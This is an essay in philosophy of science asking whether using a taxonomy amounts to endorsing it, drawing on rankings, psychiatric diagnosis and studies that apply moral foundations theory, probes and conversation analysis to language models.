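Campbell's law, which the social scientist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more a quantitative indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor. School tests are a standard example. A teacher who drills pupils for a test may despise it, so the law describes how indicators influence people who often don't endorse them. If the housing association gave priority to complaints that touched at least three foundations, tenants would soon start describing a leaking pipe as a betrayal and a desecration too, so that their complaints qualified.

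Research on university rankings bears more directly on endorsement. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools each year. The sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2009) report in *Rating the Rankings* that most educators criticise the methods behind such rankings and resent their influence, but still have to take them into account because a change in rank affects applications, alumni and employers. For their later book *Engines of Anxiety*, they drew on more than 200 interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, and studied online discussions among law school applicants.

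As Nguyen summarises the book, applicants used to choose a school by reading about its mission, talking to people and visiting. Some schools specialised in academic research, others in corporate law or in serving poor local communities. Once the rankings appeared, they dominated most applicants' choices. A school that stuck to an unusual mission usually fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their original missions and worked on what the ranking formula rewarded, chiefly the grades and test scores of new students and the employment of graduates.

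Nguyen distinguishes the deans and applicants by their motives. A dean who pursues a higher rank to keep donors may have the same values as before, as may an applicant who wants a high-ranked school because employers prefer one. But according to Espeland and Sauder, a majority of applicants seemed to care about the ranking itself and took "best" to mean whatever the magazine put at the top. This is evidence that most applicants endorsed the ranking, while the deans' behavior is evidence only that it influenced them.

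The evidence about applicants is good but not decisive. People who discuss law schools online probably care more about rank than those who don't. It is also hard to tell from a post whether its writer values prestige or no longer bothers to mention that employers do.

Nguyen calls what happened to the applicants value capture. It occurs when someone has rich or still unformed values, their surroundings offer an explicit and usually simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without any adjustment. In a 2026 interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen describes the last stage as "the simplified version takes over". Nguyen tells of a couple, John and Shelley, who spent a long European holiday turning down operas and dinners because they had not walked enough steps that day. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered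 more than friends.

The definition of value capture excludes most instrumental use, where someone picks a simple target to serve a richer aim, checks from time to time whether it still does, and drops it if it doesn't. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy can count steps for a few months and then ask whether they feel any better. As a new rock climber, Nguyen tried to advance on the usual scale of difficulty, became miserable, and began to look for elegant climbs instead.

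But Nguyen has also heard many people say that they bought a step counter for their health and realised years later that they had forgotten about health. In a milder form, which Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values the same way but use a metric to apply them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her articles by its citations.

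Application capture is the best evidence for tacit endorsement, because what governs a person's decisions now differs from what they say. The mediator, for example, might still say that she wants to understand each quarrel, but count a quarrel as understood once she has asked all five questions. The card would then have captured her standard of thoroughness. She would be treating the list as complete, which is a kind of belief in its accuracy, but she might still find the complaint about the fish ridiculous. Capture can therefore produce one kind of endorsement without the others.

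A list of moral concerns is also less likely than a ranking to change what its users value. A step counter presents its output as a score to increase. The moral foundations questionnaire also produces scores, but it doesn't present high ones as achievements. Readers may still assume that higher is better, especially if Taylor is right that explanatory maps favour some verdicts over others. An employer could also encourage this assumption by rewarding mediators who find more foundations per quarrel.

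### A historian of heresy

Around 1323 the inquisitor Bernard Gui finished a manual that sorted offenders into groups such as Manichaeans, Waldensians and Beguins, with questions to put to each. A historian who works on the inquisition's records has to learn these categories and search by them. After forty years she treats them as worth looking for, so premise 1 is true of her, but she does not think that being a Waldensian was a reason to burn someone.

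She is at more risk of accepting the inquisitor's categories than his morality. Historians usually call Gui's Manichaeans Cathars. R. I. Moore and Mark Gregory Pegg have argued that persecutors and later scholars largely invented the organised Cathar church described in textbooks. Other specialists disagree. If Moore and Pegg are right, generations of historians who detested the inquisition still wrongly believed its categories were accurate.

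A defender of the argument can object that the historian does not meet the condition in premise 2, because her decisions do not affect the people she classifies, who died seven centuries ago. A fair test requires someone whose use of a taxonomy affects living people.

### Codes for the insurer

Psychiatrists and psychologists use two major taxonomies of mental disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Insurers often require a code from one of them. Psychotherapy Networker's *The Cult of DSM* describes a therapist who gives a client named Fred a harmless-sounding diagnosis because no insurer will pay for therapy to work out the meaning of his life. *The DSM and Professional Practice* (Halpin, 2016) reports the sociologist Owen Whooley's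 finding that psychiatrists in private practice "fudge" diagnoses so that insurance will cover their patients.

A clinician who fudges a diagnosis uses a taxonomy in decisions that affect other people's money, treatment and medical records, and may do so every week. She doesn't believe the diagnosis and uses the code only because the insurer wants it. She may still accept the same diagnosis for her colleagues' patients, since she can think that depression is a sound category and that her own patient doesn't belong in it. But a clinician who distrusts the whole diagnostic manual can file the same form.

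It is harder to say how many clinicians are like this. In *Do mental health professionals use diagnostic classifications the way we think they do?*, Rebello and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,764 clinicians in 92 countries, of whom 1,335 answered about the ICD and 429 about the DSM. The most common use was administration or billing, with 68.1% saying they used the classification for this often or routinely. Only 57.4% said they often or routinely went through the diagnostic criteria systematically to see whether a patient met them.

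At least 25.5% of the clinicians must regularly both use a manual for paperwork and work through its criteria, and between 10.7% and 42.6% must regularly use one for paperwork without regularly working through its criteria. This second group may be using the categories without endorsing them, but the survey did not ask whether they believed in the categories, and an experienced psychiatrist may skip the criteria because she knows them by heart. The respondents also belonged to a network that the World Health Organization had set up to help revise the ICD, so they may have been more interested in classification than most clinicians.

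Clinicians use the manuals for more than billing. Respondents rated both systems most useful for assigning a diagnosis, communicating with colleagues and teaching, and least useful for choosing a treatment or predicting how a patient would fare. *Frequency of Diagnostic Classification Systems' Usage by Mental Health Professionals* (Vrigkou, Stamatakis and Umla-Runge, 2022) combined nine studies with 10,388 participants and also found that billing and assigning a diagnosis were the most frequent uses. Physicians interviewed for *Motives and modifying factors for giving or rejecting psychiatric diagnoses* explained some diagnoses as matters of fact and others by what the diagnosis would achieve. Members of the same profession, and probably the same individuals, evidently make some diagnoses out of belief and others for convenience.

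Halpin shows that a taxonomy can shape people's work even when they don't endorse it. He interviewed 27 psychiatrists and psychologists at hospitals and clinics, all of whom also did research, and observed a neuroscience laboratory. The interviewees criticised the manual's categories as scientifically weak but still organised their work around them. A researcher comparing the brains of depressed and non-depressed people used the manual's criteria to decide who counted as depressed. A team studying schizophrenia interviewed each volunteer for two to three hours and turned away anyone with schizophrenia who also had another disorder. The findings of such a study will be about people who fit the manual's categories neatly, whatever the researchers think of the manual.

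Unlike Whooley's psychiatrists, who worked around the text, Halpin's institutional clinicians followed it and sometimes gave more precise diagnoses than it required. Halpin's sample is small and was recruited through flyers and personal networks, but the contrast suggests that a person's employer affects how much distance they can keep from a list. It also supports premise 2 in its causal sense and counts against premise 3, since these clinicians gave the categories a great deal of weight while having many reservations about them.

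People trained on a taxonomy may doubt it less than their teachers do. *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* quotes a leading textbook's remark that there is little reason to believe the DSM's categories are valid. It also reports teachers' complaints that students treat the diagnoses as real things and so overlook important features of patients' experience. If the teachers are right, a profession can doubt its categories in a textbook and still train students to notice little else. The students seem to use the categories out of habit, and possibly because they believe them to be accurate.

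According to *The DSM at a Crossroads*, diagnoses designed for clinical use now also appear in statutes, special education lawsuits and hearings on whether to confine sexually violent offenders. Judges at these hearings have usually not heard the doubts that clinicians express to one another.

### Safeguards

The mediator could take several precautions, and each is aimed at one of the argument's three premises.

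| Safeguard | What the mediator would do | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Several taxonomies | Use the five foundations one month and Curry's seven rules of cooperation the next | Premise 1, because no single list fixes what is worth looking for |
| Open residual category | Add a blank box and ask "What else?" | Premise 1, because she also looks for what the list omits |
| Reporting how results change with the list | State how many quarrels would count as moral ones under a different list | Premise 3, because the report carries a reservation |
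| Date for review | Decide each January whether to keep the card | Premise 2, because use no longer continues by default |
| Debating the value assumptions | Ask tenants whether disgust should count | Premise 3, because nothing remains tacit |

Alternating between lists helps only where the lists differ. Landy and Bartels named honesty as a concern that Haidt's categories probably miss, and it is not among Curry's seven rules either. A mediator who used both lists could still overlook the lie that started a quarrel.

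The blank box would help there, and clinicians' habits suggest that people will use one. Both psychiatric manuals have residual categories for "other" or "unspecified" disorders. In the survey by First and colleagues, most clinicians used these categories at least sometimes, and about 12% of ICD users and 19% of DSM users did so often or routinely. The most common reasons were that a patient fitted no specific category or that the clinician knew too little to choose one. A residual category protects against a bad list only if somebody reads what goes into it. If people used the blank box for thirty complaints about lying, for example, that would be a good reason to print a new card.

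A report on how the results change can partly serve as a disclaimer for people who never saw the card, and it is harder to ignore than a written caveat because it contains a number. A housing officer may skip a paragraph on the limits of moral psychology, but will probably notice that the share of moral quarrels falls by half under another list. If the Human Development Index had come with a second ranking that used different weights, a government that had climbed in one and dropped in the other would have had to ask why.

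Reviews can go wrong if the reviewers use the list itself to judge whether it works. An association that asks each January whether mediators filled in every box will learn only that they did. Nguyen's person with the step counter asks whether they feel better, which the counter does not measure. The mediator would likewise have to ask whether tenants were getting on and whether any of them felt she had missed the point.

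Anna Alexandrova's proposal is the most demanding. When scientific claims mix description with evaluation, she recommends that researchers make the value assumptions explicit, check whether people disagree about them and, if so, consult those the research affects. *The DSM at a Crossroads* makes a related proposal for psychiatry, that a more diverse group of people write the DSM and make their reasons public.

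People who debate an assumption may decide to keep it. The tenants might conclude that disgust deserves weight when they share a landing. The association would then endorse a concern about purity, but it would do so openly, with reasons, and after a discussion that included the neighbour who guts fish. Alexandrova's proposal remedies only tacit endorsement, so anyone worried about endorsement of every kind will need something else.

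A debate could also settle what the taxonomy is for, which pragmatic users tend to leave vague. In *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, the psychiatrist Harold Pincus compares people who write diagnostic manuals to a baseball umpire who calls pitches in whatever way is useful. A reply in the same discussion points out that this umpire has no external standard for what is useful, and that Soviet-style commissars found it useful to call dissent a mental illness. Someone who uses a taxonomy purely as a tool still endorses a purpose, which can be worse than the categories themselves, even if they endorse none of those categories.

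None of the five safeguards stops a taxonomy from having effects, because any list that people use will draw attention to some complaints and leave others unnoticed.

### Inevitably, often, unless prevented

The claim that using a taxonomy inevitably means endorsing it is the easiest version of the use claim to reject, because one counterexample is enough. A therapist may distrust the whole diagnostic manual and enter a code only so that an insurer will pay, in which case she does not endorse the manual in any of the three ways. Users only have to believe, if they are to be coherent, that the list works for their purpose.

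The claim that instrumental use "often" becomes endorsement needs a count. The law school research shows that it can happen to a large share of a group, but that research concerns a national ranking, which puts schools in order and affects careers, so the result may not apply to a taxonomy. Surveys of clinicians have counted uses, not beliefs. A direct test would give the card to half of a group of new mediators, take it away after a year, and then present everyone with the same quarrels. If those who had used the card still asked about disgust, they would have acquired a habit. If they also judged the fish-gutting more harshly than the others did, even in an empty building, they would have come to endorse the concern. On present evidence, it is plausible that people who use a list often come to believe it is complete, but much less plausible that they often come to believe its concerns are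 reasons to act.

"Unless prevented" is a stronger claim than "often", though it sounds more cautious, because it implies that everybody who lacks a safeguard will end up endorsing the list. The psychiatrists who fudge diagnoses seem to have needed no review date or committee, only their own low opinion of a label. A defender could count that opinion as prevention, but the claim would then be that people come to endorse a list unless something stops them, which is true of any list and any belief.

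The claim that using a list leads people to endorse it becomes informative when we specify the conditions. This seems most likely if people learn the list before they have views of their own, work for an institution that rewards its use, and never have occasion to question it. Psychiatry students may be in roughly that position, and the mediator's successor would be too if she inherited the card without hearing why anyone had picked it.

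## Moral taxonomies in the testing of AI systems

A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. People ask these models whether to report a colleague or forgive a brother, and researchers want to know what moral judgments the answers express. To find out, they have mostly used lists of moral concerns that psychologists made for studying people.

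### Which lists researchers use

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews research that gives psychological tests to language models. To test values in general, researchers most often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, tradition and benevolence. On morality, the review begins with moral foundations theory, which many studies apply. The alternatives include tests derived from Kohlberg's stages.

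A shared list of moral concerns makes results comparable, but if most researchers use the same one, most findings about the moral judgments of language models will be about the items on it.

Ye and colleagues use "values" to mean only a regular pattern in a model's answers, not a state of mind. They also ask whether a trait such as loyalty means the same thing in a model as in a person. It may not, because a model's questionnaire answers often suggest different values from those it expresses in open conversation.

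Some researchers give the model a questionnaire. Others describe a dilemma and label each possible action with a moral concern. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, took the second approach because they thought the existing questionnaires were too short and might have appeared in the models' training text. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 1,079 dilemmas. Each dilemma had six possible actions, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty.

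Models from four companies chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. This may be partly because some concerns were harder to write dilemmas for. Jotautaitė and colleagues count 1,068 scenarios that represent care but only 803 that represent sanctity.

The format of the question also mattered. GPT-4o rarely picked the sanctity option from several, but agreed to it comparatively often when it was the only option. Jotautaitė and colleagues call this inconsistent, which seems too harsh, because a man may think he ought to keep his grandmother's wedding ring and still sell it to pay for his child's operation. Meta's Llama-3-70b showed the opposite pattern for the authority option, often choosing it from several but rejecting it when it was presented alone. That is harder to defend, although someone forced to choose among six things they dislike might pick the least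 bad.

### Twenty-one models and an American survey

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared the moral judgments of 21 models from six companies with those of people. The models rated how wrong the act was in each of 116 one-sentence stories, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Scott Clifford and colleagues had written most of the stories to fit the foundations, including liberty, and others to show breaches of social norms only. In a loyalty story, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The human baseline was the average rating from a sample of American adults whom Clifford and colleagues had surveyed by 2015.

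For each company and each foundation, Kirgis calculated:

difference = average, over the stories, of (model's rating − average human rating)

On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so the trend may not have continued in newer models. Kirgis also acknowledges that the study used only 116 stories and one human sample.

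Kirgis takes the results as support for applying the theory to models, but the results are mixed. Models that gave high ratings for loyalty also tended to give high ratings for authority and sanctity, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that ratings for care and fairness will be correlated, but they were not strongly correlated, and care was instead correlated with authority and sanctity. The differences between models do not favour the theory's list of concerns over another, because researchers could sort the same ratings under Curry's seven rules and would still find differences.

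### What "bias" means

Kirgis describes the study as documenting the "bias and variance" of the models' responses relative to the human baseline. In everyday speech, calling a judge biased is an accusation. In statistics, the bias of an estimate is only the gap between its average and the true value:

bias = average estimate − true value

A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high on average has a bias of two kilograms, where "bias" means average error and does not imply unfairness.

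The statistical reading of "bias" requires a true value, though it sounds neutral. Kirgis's formula uses the average American rating as that value. This would be correct if Kirgis had asked the models to predict how Americans would answer. But the task was to rate how wrong the behaviour was, and the American average is the right answer to that question only if an act is exactly as wrong as Americans on average think. Kirgis doesn't claim this, so "difference" would have been a more accurate word than "bias".

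Suppose Americans rate the employee's joke at 2.4 and a model rates it at 1.6. There are at least three ways to report this:

| Report | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model's rating is 0.8 lower than the American average | Only the two numbers |
| The model underestimates by 0.8 how wrong Americans think the joke is | The model was trying to predict Americans' ratings |
| The model undervalues loyalty | Loyalty deserves more weight than the model's rating gives it |

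Kirgis writes that most models "overvalue liberal foundations and undervalue conservative foundations", again relative to the baseline. That qualification keeps the sentence descriptive. But "overvalue" ordinarily means valuing something more than it deserves, so the finding becomes a criticism of the models when someone quotes it without the qualification.

The measured bias also depends on the choice of baseline. By this measure, a strong liberal who took the survey would probably count as undervaluing loyalty too. If Clifford and colleagues had surveyed people in Delhi, the same model's answers would have shown a different bias. Matching a survey average is also not always good, since a model that matched average American opinion in the 1950s would have condemned interracial marriage.

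Kirgis goes beyond describing the drift away from the human average, calling it "(possibly) concerning" and urging policymakers to deliberate about the importance of moral foundations for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. But Kirgis does not say which foundations models should have, and asks whether matching a human baseline is the goal.

Kirgis's paper recommends discussing the values of language models in the terms of moral foundations theory. Anyone who answers its question "What do we want the moral foundations of LLMs to be?" assumes that language models have moral foundations and that Haidt's list contains the candidates. Honesty isn't on that list, yet Kirgis suggests that the models' low ratings for loyalty may arise because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train for. If so, a policymaker who looked only at the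 six scores would see a shortage of loyalty and miss the honesty that caused it.

### Looking for categories inside a model

Each layer of a language model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers. Researchers can look for a moral category in those numbers without asking the model anything. They often use a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the sentence as belonging to the category if the total passes a threshold. They set the weights using sentences they have already labelled, then test the probe on new ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, and two categories are similar by this measure if their directions are close.

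In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues applied a simpler version of this method to 14 models. They expanded Clifford's stories to about 200 for each of the five foundations and for social norms. To find a direction for care, they subtracted a model's average activity on the contrast stories from its average activity on the care stories. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled.

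In all seven models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, posts labeled with a moral foundation tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than non-moral posts did. This held for all five foundations, but the difference was often slight. In the median model, a randomly chosen authority post scored higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. Even these figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. Labeling errors may explain some of the weakness, since annotators often miss moral content.

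Yu and colleagues have stronger evidence that the directions affect a model's answers. When they added a foundation's direction to a model's activity, its answers to questionnaire items about that foundation shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. This happened in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

Yu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their results support theories on which morality has several parts over theories like Kurt Gray's, which reduce it to harm. Their appendix reports that the directions for loyalty and authority almost coincided in all 14 models, and that fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them. The five foundations fell roughly into three groups: care, sanctity, and the other three together. In the appendix, Yu and colleagues also say that the results do not directly test moral foundations theory as an account of human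 morality, and that it is unclear how the results relate to Gray's theory. To compare the theories fairly, they would also have had to look for perceived harm in the models and check how much of the five directions it explained.

Yu and colleagues used the 2023 version of the questionnaire, which has separate scores for equality and proportionality. They averaged the two back into a single fairness score so that they would have five scores in total. If a model's answers had moved towards equality and away from proportionality by the same amount, its fairness score would not have changed.

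### Six probes and ten ways to split them

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, including liberty, on three small open models from the research institute Ai2. The data consisted of 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each foundation. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

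In two of the models, every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. The six directions were distinct but related. Their average similarity was about 0.26 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.013 for six non-moral features such as tense and grammaticality. The similarity may reflect something moral, or only the fact that moral sentences are emotional. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations.

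The study also looked for the grouping that Haidt and his colleagues expect, with care, fairness and liberty on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. It found no evidence of this grouping in any layer of the three models. But Reblitz-Richardson warns that the test had very little statistical power. There are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, so the expected division would fit best by luck one time in ten. The lowest possible p-value was therefore 0.10, so no result could have met the 0.05 threshold that researchers usually require.

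The result still has some value, because the theory's division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten in the smallest model, and Yu and colleagues did not find it in larger models from other companies. But the two studies suggest different replacements. Care and sanctity were the pair most consistently grouped together in the August study, while each mostly stood alone in the January study.

### What a trained probe can show

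A probe's success is weak evidence that its category is a good one, because the researcher supplied the category. Suppose someone sorted wrongs into those that involve fish or flags and those that do not. A probe would very likely learn to tell them apart, since the sentences contain different words, but nobody would conclude that fish and flags are a foundation of morality. In the August study, the probes for tense, grammaticality and the other non-moral features also reached 100%.

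Each probe for the smallest model had 2,049 adjustable values but only 64 training sentences. With so many more values than sentences, some setting of the values will almost always separate the training sentences, whatever their labels. So only the test sentences count as evidence, and there were about 16 for each foundation. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

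A better test is to have a computer group the model's activity without the labels, and then compare the groups with the foundations. Reblitz-Richardson tried this on the largest of the dense models. The best score was 0.032, where 1 would be a complete match. The model contains the information needed to pick out each foundation, but its activity is not mainly organised around the foundations.

The foundations could still be the right categories, because the computer's groups might reflect topic or style, which are poor guides to morality. To choose between lists, researchers could train probes for Curry's seven rules, or for loyalty and authority combined, and test which set best predicts what a model will write in situations not used for training. The answer would probably depend on the situations, just as the best grouping of human moral concerns depends on the question.

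Reblitz-Richardson calls the choice of moral foundations theory "pragmatic", because six categories are a manageable number and the theory makes a prediction that researchers can test. This use of the theory is instrumental, and Reblitz-Richardson reports a result unfavourable to it. But Reblitz-Richardson also makes these categories, chosen for convenience, part of the definition of moral understanding, by saying that genuine understanding requires the ability to distinguish care from fairness and loyalty from authority. By that standard, a model that treated loyalty and authority as one concern would understand morality less well, even if Landy and Bartels are right that people often treat them as closely related.

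### Lists built from conversations

Some researchers avoid psychological theories and build a list of values from what models write. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Values in the Wild*, a study at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They began with 700,000 conversations from a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. They then prompted a Claude model to name the values Claude expressed in each conversation, using one to four words for each value.

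"Values in the Wild", a 2025 study of conversations with Claude, identified 3,307 different values expressed by the model, from "filial piety" to "architectural clarity". The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. A computer grouped similar values into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

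Huang and colleagues say they worked from observations rather than a theory partly to reduce cultural and ideological bias. This removed one source of bias, but they still had to make most of the decisions they would otherwise have taken from a theory.

| Decision | What Huang and colleagues did | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Which conversations to study | Left out those with mainly factual answers | Include them, since an answer about history can be honest or misleading |
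| What counts as a value | Any normative consideration that seemed to guide the answer | Only considerations of right and wrong |
| Who identifies the values | A Claude model | People, or another company's model |
| How finely to group them | Four levels, with five clusters at the top | Stop at 26 |
| What to call the groups | Generated names, then edited them by hand | Ask users what the groups have in common |

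Huang and colleagues' definition of a value had a large effect. Professionalism is a value, but few people would call an unprofessional email immoral. Psychologists who use Haidt's list have to decide what counts as moral, and Huang and colleagues avoided that question by using a much broader category.

The instructions also influenced the model's results. The prompt included instructions to look for places where the assistant supported the user's values and helped achieve them, so helpfulness unsurprisingly came first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude, which Anthropic trained to be helpful, may tend to identify helpfulness. Human reviewers approved 98.8% of the results in a check of 80 conversations, but they were judging answers they had already seen, and nobody measured how often the reviewers agreed with one another.

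Requests for prayers were harder to classify. "Religious devotion" clearly guides the wording of a prayer, but Huang and colleagues were unsure whether to attribute it to the assistant. Raz's idea of a detached statement fits this case, because someone can write a good prayer on another person's behalf without believing any of it. The researchers counted any value that shaped the text, so their list includes some that the assistant was only expressing for somebody else.

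Ye and colleagues mention another way to build a list of values, starting from words. Psychologists have long assumed that a language will have words for the differences between people that its speakers care about. They collect those words and use statistics to group the ones that go together, and several teams have now used similar methods to propose lists of values for language models. These teams still have to choose a language, decide which words name values and settle how many groups to keep. Huang and colleagues also had to choose a language, and they used short English labels to summarise conversations in every language.

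A list built from data has an important advantage: it can contain things nobody thought to look for. Huang and colleagues found values such as "dominance" and "amorality" in a tiny fraction of conversations. A questionnaire about the five foundations would not have included these values. Some of the conversations were possible cases of users getting around the model's safeguards, and the researchers passed them on to Anthropic's safety teams.

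### A shift that nobody recorded

Suppose a company updates its assistant every month and wants to know whether the assistant's moral judgments have changed. Its developers give each version 100 stories, 20 for each of the original five foundations and none for liberty, and average the ratings on Kirgis's scale from 0 to 4.

| Concern | March version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.3 | 3.3 |
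| Fairness | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Loyalty | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Authority | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Sanctity | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Average of the five | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Liberty (not tested) | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The developers report that nothing has changed. In May, a woman tells the assistant that her fiancé insists she switch to his political party, a situation close to one of Clifford's liberty stories. The assistant would have called this seriously wrong in March, but now it suggests that she is making too much of it.

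Even if the developers had tested liberty, they might have looked only at the average of all six scores. That average would have fallen from 2.58 to 2.38, which they could easily have attributed to chance.

Was the choice of five concerns value-laden? Suppose the developers chose them to compare their results with published ones and to avoid delaying the release by writing more stories, and that nobody at the company had any opinion about liberty.

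The choice was certainly value-laden in Ward's objectual sense, because it affected how the company's users fared. Like the research team's choice of a free questionnaire, it was also value-laden in the motivational sense, in this case because of the wish to release on time. It was very probably value-laden in the causal sense too, because the developers inherited their list.

The rational sense is less straightforward. Releasing on time is a reason to prefer a shorter test, but whether it is a good enough reason depends on how much harm an unnoticed change could do. To justify the choice fully, one would have to weigh that harm, as in the argument from inductive risk. Moral values therefore bear on whether the choice was justified, even if the developers never thought about the harm and had no moral motive.

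The developers' choice of categories hurt somebody, even though they did care about freedom. They could have avoided some of the trouble by reporting no change in five concerns, rather than no change in the assistant's moral judgments.

Adding liberty would fix this case, but honesty isn't among the six either and could shift just as easily. The developers would do better to give both versions a large and varied set of real requests, look for answers that differ, and only then sort the differences into categories. They could also use Huang and colleagues' method, which needs no fixed list. But that method works only after people have started using a model, and to protect users' privacy it leaves out anything that appears in only a few conversations. If the woman with the fiancé were one of only two people to raise the subject that week, the developers would still not learn of it.
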